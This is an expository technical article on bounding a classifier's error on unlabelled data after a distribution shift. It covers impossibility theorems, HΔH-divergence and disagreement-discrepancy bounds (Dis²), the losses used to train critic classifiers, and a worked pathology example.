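# Estimating a Classifier's Error on Unlabelled Data After a Distribution Shift: Disagreement-Based Bounds and Their Assumptions

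## Why the error on new data cannot be read off without labels

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. People usually measure its error rate by running it on examples whose correct classes are known and counting the mistakes. That rate applies to new inputs only while they resemble those examples. When the new inputs differ, which researchers call a distribution shift, the classifier may do much worse, and often nobody has labelled the new inputs. Estimating error under distribution shift means working out, without those labels, how much worse the classifier does.

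On Camelyon17, a set of breast cancer tissue images from several hospitals, a classifier's accuracy at the hospitals that supplied its training data is a poor guide to its accuracy at a new one. The classifier's task is to decide whether a small patch of tissue contains any tumour. In *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for shifts of this kind, standard models averaged 93.2% accuracy at the training hospitals and 70.3% at a hospital they had never seen. Some of that gap may arise because the new hospital's slides are harder to classify, but much of the shift lies in how each hospital stains and scans its tissue. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) compared many models on the same data, and those with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% at the new one.

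Newer models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. In *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology*, Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on top of large pre-trained pathology models. With one of these models, accuracy at telling two kidney cancers apart fell from 93.2% within a hospital to 86.0% across hospitals. Labels from the new hospital would make it possible to measure the error there directly, but expert annotation takes time and money. In other fields, the labels come too late. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) note in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that a lender learns of a default months after granting the loan.

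### The basic terms

The source domain is the distribution that supplied the labelled data, here the old hospitals. The target domain is the new distribution, for which we have only inputs. The classifier under test, ĥ, is already trained and stays fixed. The true labelling, y*, is the function that gives each input its correct class.

The 0-1 error of ĥ on a domain is the share of inputs it gets wrong, each mistake counting as 1 and each correct answer as 0. The disagreement between two classifiers h and h' is the share of inputs to which they give different classes:

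ε_T(h, h') = probability, over target inputs x, that h(x) ≠ h'(x)

and ε_S(h, h') is the same quantity on the source. Error is then a special case, the disagreement between ĥ and y*. Anyone holding two classifiers and a pile of unlabelled images can measure how often the two disagree. What nobody holds on the target is y*.

A hypothesis class is the set of classifiers a method can choose from, such as all linear functions of a list of numbers. In a neural network, that list is usually the features, which are the network's last internal representation of the input. The network computes a raw score for each class from the features, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit.

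Shifts come in several kinds, depending on what stays put:

- Under covariate shift the mix of inputs changes, but any given input keeps the same label (or the same probability of each label). A new stain that makes every slide pinker is the standard picture.
- Under label shift the mix of classes changes, but each class looks as it did before. A referral centre that sees more cancers, with the same equipment, would be a case.
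- The labelling rule itself can change. Two hospitals might draw the line differently on how many stray cells make a patch count as tumour, so that the same image gets different labels.

The density of a domain at an input x, written p_S(x) for the source and p_T(x) for the target, measures how common inputs like x are in that domain. The density ratio p_T(x)/p_S(x) measures how much more common they are in the target than in the source. The overlap is the region of inputs that are reasonably common in both domains. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) defines it exactly as the set of inputs whose density exceeds a threshold α in both. Its example uses two bell curves, with the source centred on −3, the target centred on 3, and α = 0.02. If each curve has a standard deviation of 2, the overlap runs from about −1.3 to 1.3, and the density ratio is 1 at the midpoint and about 90 at x = 3.

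A domain classifier is a model trained to predict whether an input came from the source or the target. It needs no class labels, because the origin of each input is already known, and its uncertainty about an input is a rough sign that the source and target overlap there. The two are easy to tell apart with pathology features. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten models and could predict the medical centre from their features more accurately than the cancer type. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which summarises that evaluation, reports that the medical centre was predicted with 93–99% accuracy for all but one model.

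Domain-adversarial training trains a network to produce features that serve the main task but from which a domain classifier cannot tell the domains apart. This is meant to make a classifier that works on the source features also work on the target features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, limits the method to cases where some representation keeps the label information and drops only nuisance variation.

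### Two labellings that no data can separate

Suppose ĥ classifies 1,000 patches from the new hospital as tumour or healthy, and labelling A agrees with it on 950 of them. Labelling B gives every patch from the new hospital the opposite label to A, so it agrees with ĥ on the other 50. On the old hospitals' data, A and B are identical and fit every label. The error of ĥ on the 1,000 new patches is 5% if A is correct and 95% if B is correct.

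An analyst can look at the source images and their labels, the target images, the predictions, features and logits of ĥ, and any further model she trains from these. All of these are the same whether A or B is true, so any procedure she follows returns the same number in both cases (or the same distribution of numbers, if the procedure involves chance). An answer of 5% is right under A but 90 points off under B, and an answer of 50% is 45 points off under either. An upper bound that holds in both cases must be at least 95%, and it must be 100% if she also allows for the labelling that contradicts ĥ on every patch. Collecting more unlabelled patches does not help, because their labels could also be flipped under B.

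B can reasonably be dismissed as absurd because staining differences do not turn every tumour into healthy tissue, but this relies on an assumption about the true labels that comes from outside the data. Every method for this problem relies on some such assumption, and the methods differ in which one they use and how explicit it is.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved a version of this for the related task of learning a good target classifier. They asked which combinations of three common assumptions are enough for that task: covariate shift, similar inputs in the two domains, and a low joint error. The joint error, written λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the hypothesis class achieves. To measure how much the inputs differ, they compared how often two classifiers in the class disagree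 on the source with how often they disagree on the target, and took twice the largest difference over all pairs.

One construction places points at tiny equal steps along a line and assigns them alternately to the source and the target. Every source point is labelled 0. The hypothesis class contains only thresholds, classifiers that output 1 to the left of some cut and 0 to the right. Any two thresholds disagree only on an interval, which contains nearly equal fractions of the source and target points, so the domains count as nearly identical. Covariate shift also holds, but only trivially, because no point belongs to both domains and so none can change its label. Yet the target points might all be 0 or all be 1. A classifier that always outputs 0 has zero source error in both cases, but its target error is 0% in the first and 100% in the second.

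A low joint error λ would exclude the bad case here, because no threshold can give alternating labels to neighbouring points. But a low joint error and covariate shift together are still not enough. Ben-David and colleagues place the whole target in a part of the line that holds only a small fraction of the source. Labels there hardly affect the source error, so λ stays small whether they are all 1s or all 0s. Any classifier's target errors under these two labellings sum to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

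Those theorems concern learning, but estimating the accuracy of a fixed classifier is in general no easier. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be identified only if the source data, the target inputs and the assumptions together determine the target labelling. This holds even when both observed distributions are known exactly, so larger samples do not remove the requirement.

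*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, July 2026) extends the point to classifiers that return a set of plausible labels and must include the right one often enough for every class separately. It constructs two target distributions with the same source data and the same target inputs, which differ in whether a certain region of inputs belongs to class c. A rule that sees no target labels must behave identically on both, so to be safe it has to list c throughout much of that region, which is unnecessary on one of the two distributions. This is not a theorem about error estimates, but as with the 95% bound above, an answer that is safe under both possibilities is needlessly loose under one of them.

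### Assumptions that restore an answer

Under covariate shift, the analyst can reuse the source labels if every kind of target input also appears in the source. She counts ĥ's mistakes on source examples, weighting each example by its density ratio p_T(x)/p_S(x), so that inputs more common in the target than in the source count for more. Under label shift, she weights each example by the change in its class's frequency, p_T(y)/p_S(y). She can work out this ratio from the target inputs because the distribution of inputs within each class has not changed. Garg and colleagues give both methods and show that they conflict.

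The same unlabelled data can imply a higher or a lower error, depending on what we assume about the shift. Suppose a classifier labels dark patches as tumour and pale ones as healthy. At the old hospital, half the patches are tumour, and 90% of tumour patches and 30% of healthy ones are dark, so the error is 20%. At the new hospital, only 36% of patches are dark. Label shift assumes that the share of dark patches within each class is unchanged. The tumour share must then have dropped to 10%, and the error rises to 28%, nearly all of it false alarms. Covariate shift assumes instead that a quarter of dark patches are still healthy and an eighth of pale ones are still tumour, so the error falls to 17%.

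Leest and colleagues met this problem in data from a music streaming service, where a model predicts which users will cancel. Recorded activity can fall because people listen less, or because a fault in the data pipeline writes zeros into half the records. The researchers estimated the model's F1 score, a measure between 0 and 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. Weighting by the density ratio gave an estimate that was off by 0.01 when behaviour had changed and by 0.16 when the pipeline had failed. Another method, which assumes each user's outcome stays the same while the recorded values change, was off by 0.41 when behaviour had changed and by 0.05 when the pipeline had failed. Assuming no shift at all would have given errors of 0.12 and 0.09, so in both cases the method with the wrong assumption was less accurate than ignoring the shift.

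Garg and colleagues find that the error can be determined under covariate shift, while Ben-David and colleagues find that covariate shift hardly helps, mostly because they make different assumptions about support, the set of inputs that can occur at all. Garg and colleagues require the source to cover everything the target contains. Ben-David and colleagues do not, but they point out that giving each missing point a minute probability in the source would meet this requirement without solving the problem, because a sample of ordinary size would almost never contain those points. Coverage therefore makes the error determinable with unlimited data, but may not help with a few thousand slides. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes the same problem with density-ratio weights: they are right on average in the long run, but they vary wildly from sample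 to sample and cannot be used where the source lacks coverage, which is typical of high-dimensional inputs such as images. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that even under very strong assumptions, the number of samples a learner needs grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. Pathology features can be used to identify the hospital 93–99% of the time, which suggests that real cases can be nearly this hard.

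A classifier's target error is close to its source error if the inputs are similar across the two domains and the joint error λ is also low. For every classifier in the class, the two errors differ by at most λ plus the distance between the domains. The analyst can estimate the distance from unlabelled inputs, but she cannot compute λ, which includes a target error, so she has to assume it is small. Domain-adversarial training still requires this assumption. It reduces the distance between the domains as measured on the features, but *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which the features have the same distribution in both domains and the source error is small, yet the classifier still fails on the target.

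Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, accept that no bound can hold for all shifts. They derive an upper limit on the error without knowing the true labelling, by assuming that ĥ's disagreement with the true labels rises no more from source to target than its disagreement with a second classifier, trained to agree with ĥ on the source and contradict it on the target. Labelling B would break this assumption if no classifier in the chosen class could match the source labels and still contradict ĥ on 95% of the new patches.

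### How to score an estimate

To test a method, researchers take benchmarks that have target labels, hide the labels, and compare the method's predicted error with the true error. Each data point in such a test is one classifier applied to one target domain, not a single image. Rosenfeld and Garg use three measures.

Mean absolute error is the average absolute difference between the predicted and true error. Coverage is the share of shifts on which the predicted error is at least as large as the true error, and so is a valid upper limit. (Han and colleagues use "coverage" to mean how often a prediction set contains the right label.) Average overestimation is the average amount by which the method overstated accuracy on the shifts where the predicted error was too low.

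| Shift | Predicted error | True error | Gap | Limit held? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 10% | 5 points | yes |
| 2 | 18% | 20% | 2 points | no |
| 3 | 35% | 30% | 5 points | yes |
| 4 | 30% | 40% | 10 points | no |

In this made-up example, the mean absolute error is 5.5 points, coverage is 50%, and the average overestimation of accuracy is 6 points, the mean of 2 and 10. A method that always predicted 100% error would have perfect coverage and no overestimation of accuracy, but its mean absolute error would be 75 points. A method that predicted slightly too little error on every shift would have an excellent mean absolute error but zero coverage. For a hospital deciding whether to switch a classifier on, underestimating the error, as on shift 4, is the dangerous kind of mistake, yet it counts for no more in the mean absolute error than overestimating the error by 10 points.

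## Bounding the error with a hostile second classifier

Rosenfeld and Garg's method, Dis², gives an upper limit on the target error rather than a best guess. Researchers had derived such limits long before, using the same measurement of how often two classifiers disagree in each domain. The older limits are mathematically sound, but for neural networks they are usually too high to be useful. Most of what Dis² does differently addresses the causes of that looseness.

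### A distance over every pair of classifiers

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues stated their impossibility theorems with a distance called the HΔH-divergence. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, had already used it to bound the target error in tasks with two classes. It is twice the largest gap between source and target disagreement over all pairs in the hypothesis class H:

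d = 2 · max over h, h' in H of |ε_S(h, h') − ε_T(h, h')|

The HΔH-divergence compares the two domains only on regions of inputs where classifiers in H can disagree. A distance that compared them on every possible region would also count differences that could not cause any classifier in H to make mistakes, and nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions.

For every classifier h in H, the bound is then

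ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d/2 + λ

where λ is the joint error. The proof goes through g, the classifier in H that attains it. If h gets a target input wrong, then either h disagrees with g there or g is wrong too, so ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h, g) + ε_T(g). By the definition of d, the disagreement between h and g on the target exceeds their disagreement on the source by at most d/2. And on the source, h and g can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so ε_S(h, g) is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(g). Adding these up gives the bound, since ε_S(g) + ε_T(g) is λ.

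This bound is usually vacuous, meaning it is too high to rule anything out. It covers every classifier in H at once, so d has to allow for the worst pair in the class, including pairs nobody would train. Suppose H contains all linear classifiers on some set of pathology features, and one of them separates the old hospital's patches from the new hospital's with 95% accuracy on each. H also contains a constant classifier that gives every patch the class the first one uses for the old hospital. The two disagree on 95% of target patches and 5% of source patches, so d/2 is at least 0.90. A tumour classifier with 5% source error then gets an upper limit on target error of at least 95%, even if it makes no errors at the new hospital.

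Finite samples make things worse. With m unlabelled examples from each domain, Ben-David and colleagues have to add

4 · √((2D·log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m)

to the right-hand side. Here δ is the probability that the sample misleads, and D is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of points that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. Their own experiments used linear classifiers on 1,600 word counts from product reviews, for which D is 1,601, with 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews per type of product. With 5,000 reviews and δ = 0.01, this term alone is about 9.7, when no error rate can exceed 1. Getting it down to 0.05 would take roughly 420 million reviews per domain. They acknowledged that their data were far too few for the bound to give meaningful numbers, and used it only to predict how the error would rise and fall as they mixed source and target data in different proportions.

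The divergence is also computationally intractable to calculate exactly, even for linear classifiers. Ben-David and colleagues approximated it by training a domain classifier, but this method can only match or underestimate the true value, and an underestimate can make the bound invalid.

Better statistics have helped with part of this problem. Breitholtz (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, evaluated existing bounds on image tasks and found that all of them were vacuous and that the sample terms caused much of the looseness. Combining the bounds with a newer technique whose sample terms depend on the data tightened them considerably. The tightest bound that could be estimated in practice used density-ratio weights and required the domains to overlap.

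### Fixing one classifier and searching for the other

An analyst with one trained classifier has no use for a guarantee about all the others. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation*, therefore hold one classifier of the pair fixed. For a given h, their disparity discrepancy is

max over h' in H of [ε_T(h', h) − ε_S(h', h)]

The search now runs over single classifiers instead of pairs, which makes it much easier. The result cannot exceed d/2 because it is a maximum over fewer cases.

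Zhang and colleagues wanted to train better classifiers rather than report an error rate. Their algorithm searches for the h' that makes the discrepancy large while adjusting the main network to make it small. Disagreement counts can't guide this training because a small change to a network usually leaves them unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the counts with a loss based on the margin, which is half the gap between a class's score and the best score among the other classes. The loss is 1 when the margin is zero or negative, 0 when it is at least a chosen ρ, and falls linearly in between. The resulting bound works for any number of classes, whereas the original covered two.

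The bound still has to hold for every network in the class, because training picks one of them after seeing the data. It therefore includes sample terms that grow with the richness of the network class, with the square of the number of label classes, and as ρ shrinks. Fixing h makes the distance smaller, but the bound still includes λ because the proof uses the best joint classifier.

Ben-David and colleagues noted that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate λ would not need to adapt a source classifier. For product reviews they assumed λ was small, because a classifier that gives positive words high weights and negative words low ones should work for both books and kitchenware. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, restates the problem for current theory, where any meaningful guarantee requires some control of λ but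 in general no one can estimate it without target labels. Stavropoulos adds that reweighting the source examples to look more like the target can shrink the discrepancy while raising λ by an arbitrary amount, and that no one could detect this increase from the unlabelled data.

Stavropoulos also proposes a tighter bound for two-class tasks. For each classifier f in H, take its disagreement with h on the target and subtract f's own source error. The largest value over all f is the shift multiaccuracy error of h. It is small when every f that fits the source labels well also agrees with h on the target, and computing it requires no target labels. The target error of h is at most this quantity plus λ. This bound still includes λ, but it is never looser than the sum of h's source error, its disparity discrepancy and λ, and it can be much tighter.

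### Replacing λ with an assumption about the critic

Rosenfeld and Garg take a route that does not pass through a joint classifier. They define the disagreement discrepancy of two classifiers as

Δ(h, h') = ε_T(h, h') − ε_S(h, h')

It lies between −1 and 1, and is negative when the two disagree less on the target than on the source. Its largest value over all h' in H is the disparity discrepancy of h, so the quantity itself was not new in 2023. The new step is to put the true labelling y* in the second slot. Disagreement with y* is error, which gives

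ε_T(ĥ) = ε_S(ĥ) + Δ(ĥ, y*)

This identity holds by definition, since Δ(ĥ, y*) is the rise in error from source to target. Δ(ĥ, y*) is as unknown as the target error, but the identity is exact and avoids the slack that a triangle inequality can introduce. It reduces the problem to finding an upper bound on Δ(ĥ, y*).

The identity assumes that y* is one function for both domains. If source and target share no inputs, this is not a restriction, because one function can apply the old hospital's rule to old images and a different rule to new ones. If they share inputs and the two hospitals label the same image differently, no single y* exists. Mishra and Liu derive a version of the bound for this case that adds λ back in.

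Let h* be the ideal critic, the classifier in H whose disagreement discrepancy with ĥ is the largest. The basic assumption is

Δ(ĥ, y*) ≤ Δ(ĥ, h*)

and from it follows ε_T(ĥ) ≤ ε_S(ĥ) + Δ(ĥ, h*). In words, if the critic's labels were the true ones, ĥ would lose at least as much accuracy as it really does.

When y* belongs to H, the assumption holds because a maximum over H is at least as large as the value at any member of H. A very rich class would therefore make the assumption safe, but it would also make the bound useless, because the class would contain critics that agree with ĥ on the source and disagree with it everywhere else. Rosenfeld and Garg choose a small class, linear functions of the features or logits of ĥ, and then have to argue that the assumption still holds.

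Their main argument is that nobody chose the true labelling y* to make ĥ look bad. ĥ learned from labels that y* supplied, but y* does not depend on ĥ, whereas the critic is the member of H that does the most damage to ĥ. If the true labelling were the worst possible one, they point out, classifiers would score exactly 0% on new domains, which essentially never happens. The assumption also only has to hold for the classifier under test, which came out of ordinary training, and not for every classifier someone could write down.

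Rosenfeld and Garg also expect y* to be close to H, citing earlier findings that a trained network's features often support an accurate linear classifier on a shifted domain, even when the network's own last layer does badly there. In the preprint of their paper, they argue more generally that if every reasonably simple labelling that fits the source labels would imply a low target error for ĥ, then a low target error is more likely than a very complicated true labelling.

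This is a claim about plausibility, and it depends on what counts as simple. A labelling that is linear in one network's features may be highly nonlinear in another's, so the same hospital and the same y* could satisfy the assumption for one classifier and violate it for another. Still, the analyst can consider whether the condition is likely to hold in her case. Rosenfeld and Garg contrast this with methods that predict accuracy from a network's confidence. Those methods also rely on some condition holding for future shifts, but their users seldom know what the condition is.

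### When the critic gives a useful answer

Rosenfeld and Garg illustrate the difference from the HΔH-divergence with a drawing of circles and squares. Four clusters at the corners of a rectangle are enough to reproduce their argument. The bottom two are the source, with squares on the left and circles on the right. The top two are the target, whose labels are unknown. Each cluster holds half of its domain's data, and H contains all straight-line classifiers.

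A horizontal line through the middle perfectly separates the source, below it, from the target, above it. One possible classifier splits the points along this line, and another gives every point the class that the first gives to points below it. The two disagree on all of the target and none of the source, so d/2 is 1. The older bound is therefore at least 100% for every classifier, including ĥ.

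Now let ĥ be the vertical line halfway between the source clusters. A critic that agrees with ĥ on both source clusters can contradict it on one target cluster, by tilting the line so that both top corners fall on the same side. It cannot contradict ĥ on both target clusters, because the labels would then alternate around the rectangle, which no straight line can produce. Contradicting ĥ on one source cluster as well does not increase the discrepancy, because the added disagreement on half the source cancels the added disagreement on half the target. The largest discrepancy is 0.5, so the bound limits the error to 50%.

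Other lines fit the source labels just as well. Suppose training had instead produced a diagonal that cuts off the bottom-left corner, so that ĥ classifies everything else as a circle, including both target clusters. A critic that cuts off the bottom-right corner agrees with ĥ on the source but labels both target clusters as squares, which gives a discrepancy of 1 and a bound of 100%. This bound is uninformative but correct, because the critic is as simple as ĥ and fits the source labels equally well, and if it is the true rule, ĥ gets every target point wrong.

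The vertical ĥ also shows that the bound can fail because it drops λ. If the true labels do alternate around the rectangle, ĥ is wrong on the whole target, and the 50% limit is false. The best straight line for both domains together must misclassify one cluster, so λ is 0.5. The bound of Zhang and colleagues, with plain counts in place of margins, is then 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, or 100%. It remains valid because λ rises exactly when the true labelling is too complicated for H. But the analyst cannot calculate λ until she has labelled the target.

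Before running any experiment, Rosenfeld and Garg expected that the bound could be too low after domain-adversarial training, which shapes the features so that domain classifiers fail. Any critic h' can serve as a domain classifier if we guess "target" wherever it disagrees with ĥ and "source" wherever it agrees. On an even mix of the two domains, this guess is right with probability (1 + Δ(ĥ, h'))/2. If no domain classifier of any kind can do better than 60% on those features, no critic can have a discrepancy above 0.2, however many mistakes ĥ makes on the target. The bound can then be too low because training has limited the critic's discrepancy without necessarily reducing the error.

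### From the ideal critic to a trained one

Nobody can compute h*. Maximising a difference of counts over all linear classifiers is intractable, and the analyst has samples, not whole distributions. What she can do is train a critic h' on a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the counts. So the assumption behind the published bound is about this trained critic:

Δ(ĥ, y*) ≤ Δ(ĥ, h')

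This requires more than the basic assumption, because a trained critic's discrepancy can equal the ideal critic's but never exceed it. Suppose the true rise in error is 0.25, the ideal critic's discrepancy is 0.30 and the trained critic's is 0.22. The basic assumption holds, but the bound can still be too low. Rosenfeld and Garg divide the shortfall into two parts. One comes from finite samples and shrinks as they grow. The other depends on how closely the surrogate loss tracks the counts, and more data does not remove it. The HΔH-divergence has the same problem, because training finds a value below the maximum and the theorem needs one at least that high. Rosenfeld and Garg include the whole gap in their assumption and train the critic to make the discrepancy as large as possible.

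Given the assumption, their theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ

ε_T(ĥ) ≤ ε_Ŝ(ĥ) + Δ̂(ĥ, h') + √((n_S + 4n_T)·log(1/δ) / (2·n_S·n_T))

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target samples, and the hats on S and Δ mark values measured on those samples. The last term is the concentration term.

The proof is short. By the assumption and the identity, the true target error is at most

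ε_S(ĥ) + ε_T(ĥ, h') − ε_S(ĥ, h')

so it remains to show that the measured version of this sum is close to the true one. Rosenfeld and Garg write the measured sum as a total of small contributions, one per sample. A target sample contributes 1/n_T if ĥ and the critic disagree on it, and 0 otherwise. For a source sample, the error and the disagreement enter together:

- If ĥ is wrong and the critic agrees with it, the contribution is 1/n_S.
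- If ĥ is right and the critic disagrees, the contribution is −1/n_S.
- In all other cases it is 0. When ĥ is wrong and the critic picks a different class, for example, the error adds 1/n_S and the disagreement takes it away again.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a total of independent contributions can fall below its expected value, given only the range of each one. Source contributions span a range of 2/n_S and target contributions a range of 1/n_T. The inequality then gives a probability of at most

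exp(−2t² / (4/n_S + 1/n_T))

that the true sum exceeds the measured one by t or more. Setting this equal to δ and solving for t yields the concentration term.

This term does not depend on the number of features, the number of classes or the richness of H. For 5,000 samples per domain and δ = 0.01 it is about 0.048, compared with 9.7 for the corresponding term in the HΔH-divergence of the review classifiers. It is smaller because ĥ and h' are both fixed before the analyst measures anything, so she needs the samples to be representative for only one pair of classifiers, not for all pairs at once. For the same reason, she must measure on held-out data, meaning examples that she did not use to train either classifier.

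The probability δ accounts only for unlucky samples, so making it smaller does not help if the assumption about the critic is false. With enough samples, the bound holds if and only if the assumption does, so anyone who later obtains target labels can check whether the assumption was true for that shift. The "almost" in the paper's title refers to this dependence on the assumption.

### Training the critic

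The analyst freezes ĥ's network, runs all source and target inputs through it, and stores the features or logits. She then trains the critic, a single linear layer, on these stored values, using ĥ's predictions as labels in both domains. She needs true labels only to measure ĥ's source error.

On the source, the critic should agree with ĥ, which is an ordinary classification task. Rosenfeld and Garg use the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where y is the class ĥ predicts and p_y is the probability the critic assigns to it. The loss is close to 0 when the critic agrees confidently and grows without limit as p_y approaches 0.

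The critic should disagree with ĥ on the target, but training it to do so by flipping the sign of the cross-entropy and minimising log p_y can fail, because this loss has no lower bound. A critic can reduce its average loss without limit by pushing p_y towards 0 on a single input, while still agreeing with ĥ on all the others. Suppose there are 100 target inputs and two classes. A critic that disagrees on every input, with the logit for ĥ's predicted class lower than the other logit by 4, has an average loss of about −4. A critic that disagrees on one input by a gap of 1,000 and agrees on the other 99 by a gap of 4 has an average loss of about −10, so training would favour it even though it disagrees on only 1% of the target. The slope of the loss with respect to the logit gap is also 0.98 where the critic disagrees by 4 but only 0.02 where it agrees by 4, so training pushes hardest on inputs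 where the critic already disagrees.

Rosenfeld and Garg designed the disagreement logistic loss to avoid this:

ℓ_dis = (1/log 2) · log(1 + exp(s_y − s̄))

Here s_y is the critic's logit for the class that ĥ chose, and s̄ is the average of its logits for all the other classes. When the critic agrees with ĥ, s_y is its highest logit, so s_y is at least s̄ and the loss is at least 1. When it disagrees, the loss is at least 0. The average loss is therefore at least the share of target inputs on which the critic agrees with ĥ, and driving the loss towards 0 also drives that share towards 0. The loss is convex in the logits, so for a linear critic it is also convex in the weights, and training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. In the example with 100 inputs, leaving out the constant 1/log 2, the critic that disagrees everywhere has an average loss of about 0.02 and the other has about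 4. With two classes, the formula reduces to the usual logistic loss with the label flipped.

A third option is the loss −log(1 − p_y) from D-BAT, a method that trains diverse sets of classifiers by making them disagree on new data. This loss is bounded below by 0, but with many classes a critic can make it small without disagreeing with ĥ. If the critic gives ĥ's class a probability of 0.15 and spreads the rest evenly over nine others, its top choice is still ĥ's class, yet the loss is only 0.16. The disagreement logistic loss prevents this by averaging the other logits.

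Rosenfeld and Garg trained critics with all three losses on their benchmarks, keeping every other setting the same. The table gives the mean discrepancy the critics reached.

| Loss on the target | On training data | On held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Negative cross-entropy | 0.356 | 0.169 |
| D-BAT | 0.815 | 0.322 |
| Disagreement logistic | 0.833 | 0.332 |

Using negative cross-entropy instead of the disagreement logistic loss would have lowered the average error bound by about 16 points without making any classifier more accurate. The disagreement logistic loss has a statistically significant advantage over D-BAT, but of only one point, and D-BAT reached very high discrepancies on some shifts. Rosenfeld and Garg suggest training critics with both of these losses, choosing between them on one part of the held-out data and evaluating the chosen critic on another, if there is enough data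 to split. The critics' discrepancies fall sharply from training data to held-out data, so they overfit heavily even though they are linear.

The full objective is the average cross-entropy over source samples plus the average disagreement loss over target samples. In theory, each loss is multiplied by a constant that puts the two on a common scale, but Rosenfeld and Garg drop both constants in practice because this often produced a higher discrepancy. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, proved that optimising this objective perfectly can still fail to find the largest discrepancy. Mishra and Liu argue that its two terms conflict where the domains overlap.

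The analyst trains critics from several random starting points and with several settings, then keeps the one with the largest discrepancy on held-out data. Picking the largest of several measurements usually biases a result upwards, which is safe here because the reported limit is at least as high as the limit from any other trained critic. The guarantee therefore holds if the assumption holds for at least one of the trained critics.

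The practitioner also has to choose whether to train the critic on the network's features or its logits. The logits are linear functions of the features, so every linear critic on the logits is also a linear critic on the features, but not the other way round. The ideal critic's discrepancy is therefore no larger on the logits than on the features, which makes the bound tighter but the assumption riskier. Rosenfeld and Garg justify the smaller set of critics by citing the finding that trained networks tend to use only about as many independent directions in their features as there are classes, so the logits should keep most of what matters. They report their main results with logits.

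Rosenfeld and Garg also tried a cruder way to shrink the class, keeping only the directions along which the features vary most. This lowered the bounds too, but many became false when too few directions were kept. There were some signs of this during training. With a sufficient set of features, the critic climbed almost at once to its highest agreement with ĥ on the source, while with too few directions it climbed slowly and unevenly. They turned this pattern into a validity score, which divides the highest agreement reached by the total distance the agreement moved, up and down, from 0 to that point. A run with agreements of 0.90, 0.97 and 0.99 after successive passes through the data scores 0.99/0.99 = 1. A run with 0.60, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.95 scores 0.95/1.15, or about 0.83. The score needs no target labels, and in their tests it rose roughly in line with the gap between the bound and the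 true error. They describe it as the first formula they considered and expect that a better one exists.

### A worked example

Suppose a tumour classifier is about to go into use at a new hospital, and the analyst has set aside 5,000 labelled patches from the old hospitals and 5,000 unlabelled patches from the new one. The classifier gets 400 of the old patches wrong, a source error of 0.08. Her best critic disagrees with it on 200 old patches and 1,550 new ones, which is 0.04 of the source and 0.31 of the target. The measured discrepancy is 0.31 − 0.04 = 0.27, and with δ = 0.01 the concentration term is 0.048. The bound is

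0.08 + 0.27 + 0.048 ≈ 0.40

If the assumption holds, then with 99% confidence the classifier is wrong on at most 40% of patches at the new hospital. The true error could be anywhere below that. Most of the limit comes from the critic, so even unlimited data would lower the limit to only 35% if the critic stayed the same.

The concentration term starts to matter with smaller samples. In the next table, only the sample sizes and δ change, while the measured error and disagreements stay the same.

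| Source samples | Target samples | δ | Concentration term | Upper limit on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.048 | 0.40 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.001 | 0.059 | 0.41 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.080 | 0.43 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.137 | 0.49 |
| 5,000 | 68 | 0.01 | 0.189 | 0.54 |

Making the bound's allowed chance of failure ten times smaller adds only one point to the bound. A shortage of source samples loosens the bound more than an equal shortage of target samples, because each source sample contributes both an error and a disagreement and so has twice the range. The last row is realistic, since some shifts in BREEDS, a group of benchmarks built from the ImageNet photo collection, have as few as 68 target samples. Rosenfeld and Garg give this small sample size as the reason their method heavily underestimates accuracy on some shifts.

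The term is this large partly because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of each contribution and ignores the fact that most source contributions are 0. A normal approximation, which uses the actual spread of the contributions, would put the term at about 0.02 for the first row and 0.13 for the last, but it would weaken the guarantee because it is only approximate.

A badly trained critic is more dangerous than a small sample because it makes the result look better. Suppose the analyst had stopped after one short training run, with a critic that disagreed on 0.04 of the source and only 0.19 of the target. The same formula would have given a limit of 0.08 + 0.15 + 0.048, or about 0.28. If the true error at the new hospital is 0.33, that limit is too low, although the limit of 0.40 holds. Without target labels, she could not detect the mistake.

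## Discounting disagreement where the domains overlap

In the worked example, the critic accounts for 27 of the 40 points in the bound. Mishra and Liu argue that critics trained for Dis² often disagree with ĥ more than the evidence warrants, which makes the bound too high. They trace the excess disagreement to inputs that are common in both domains.

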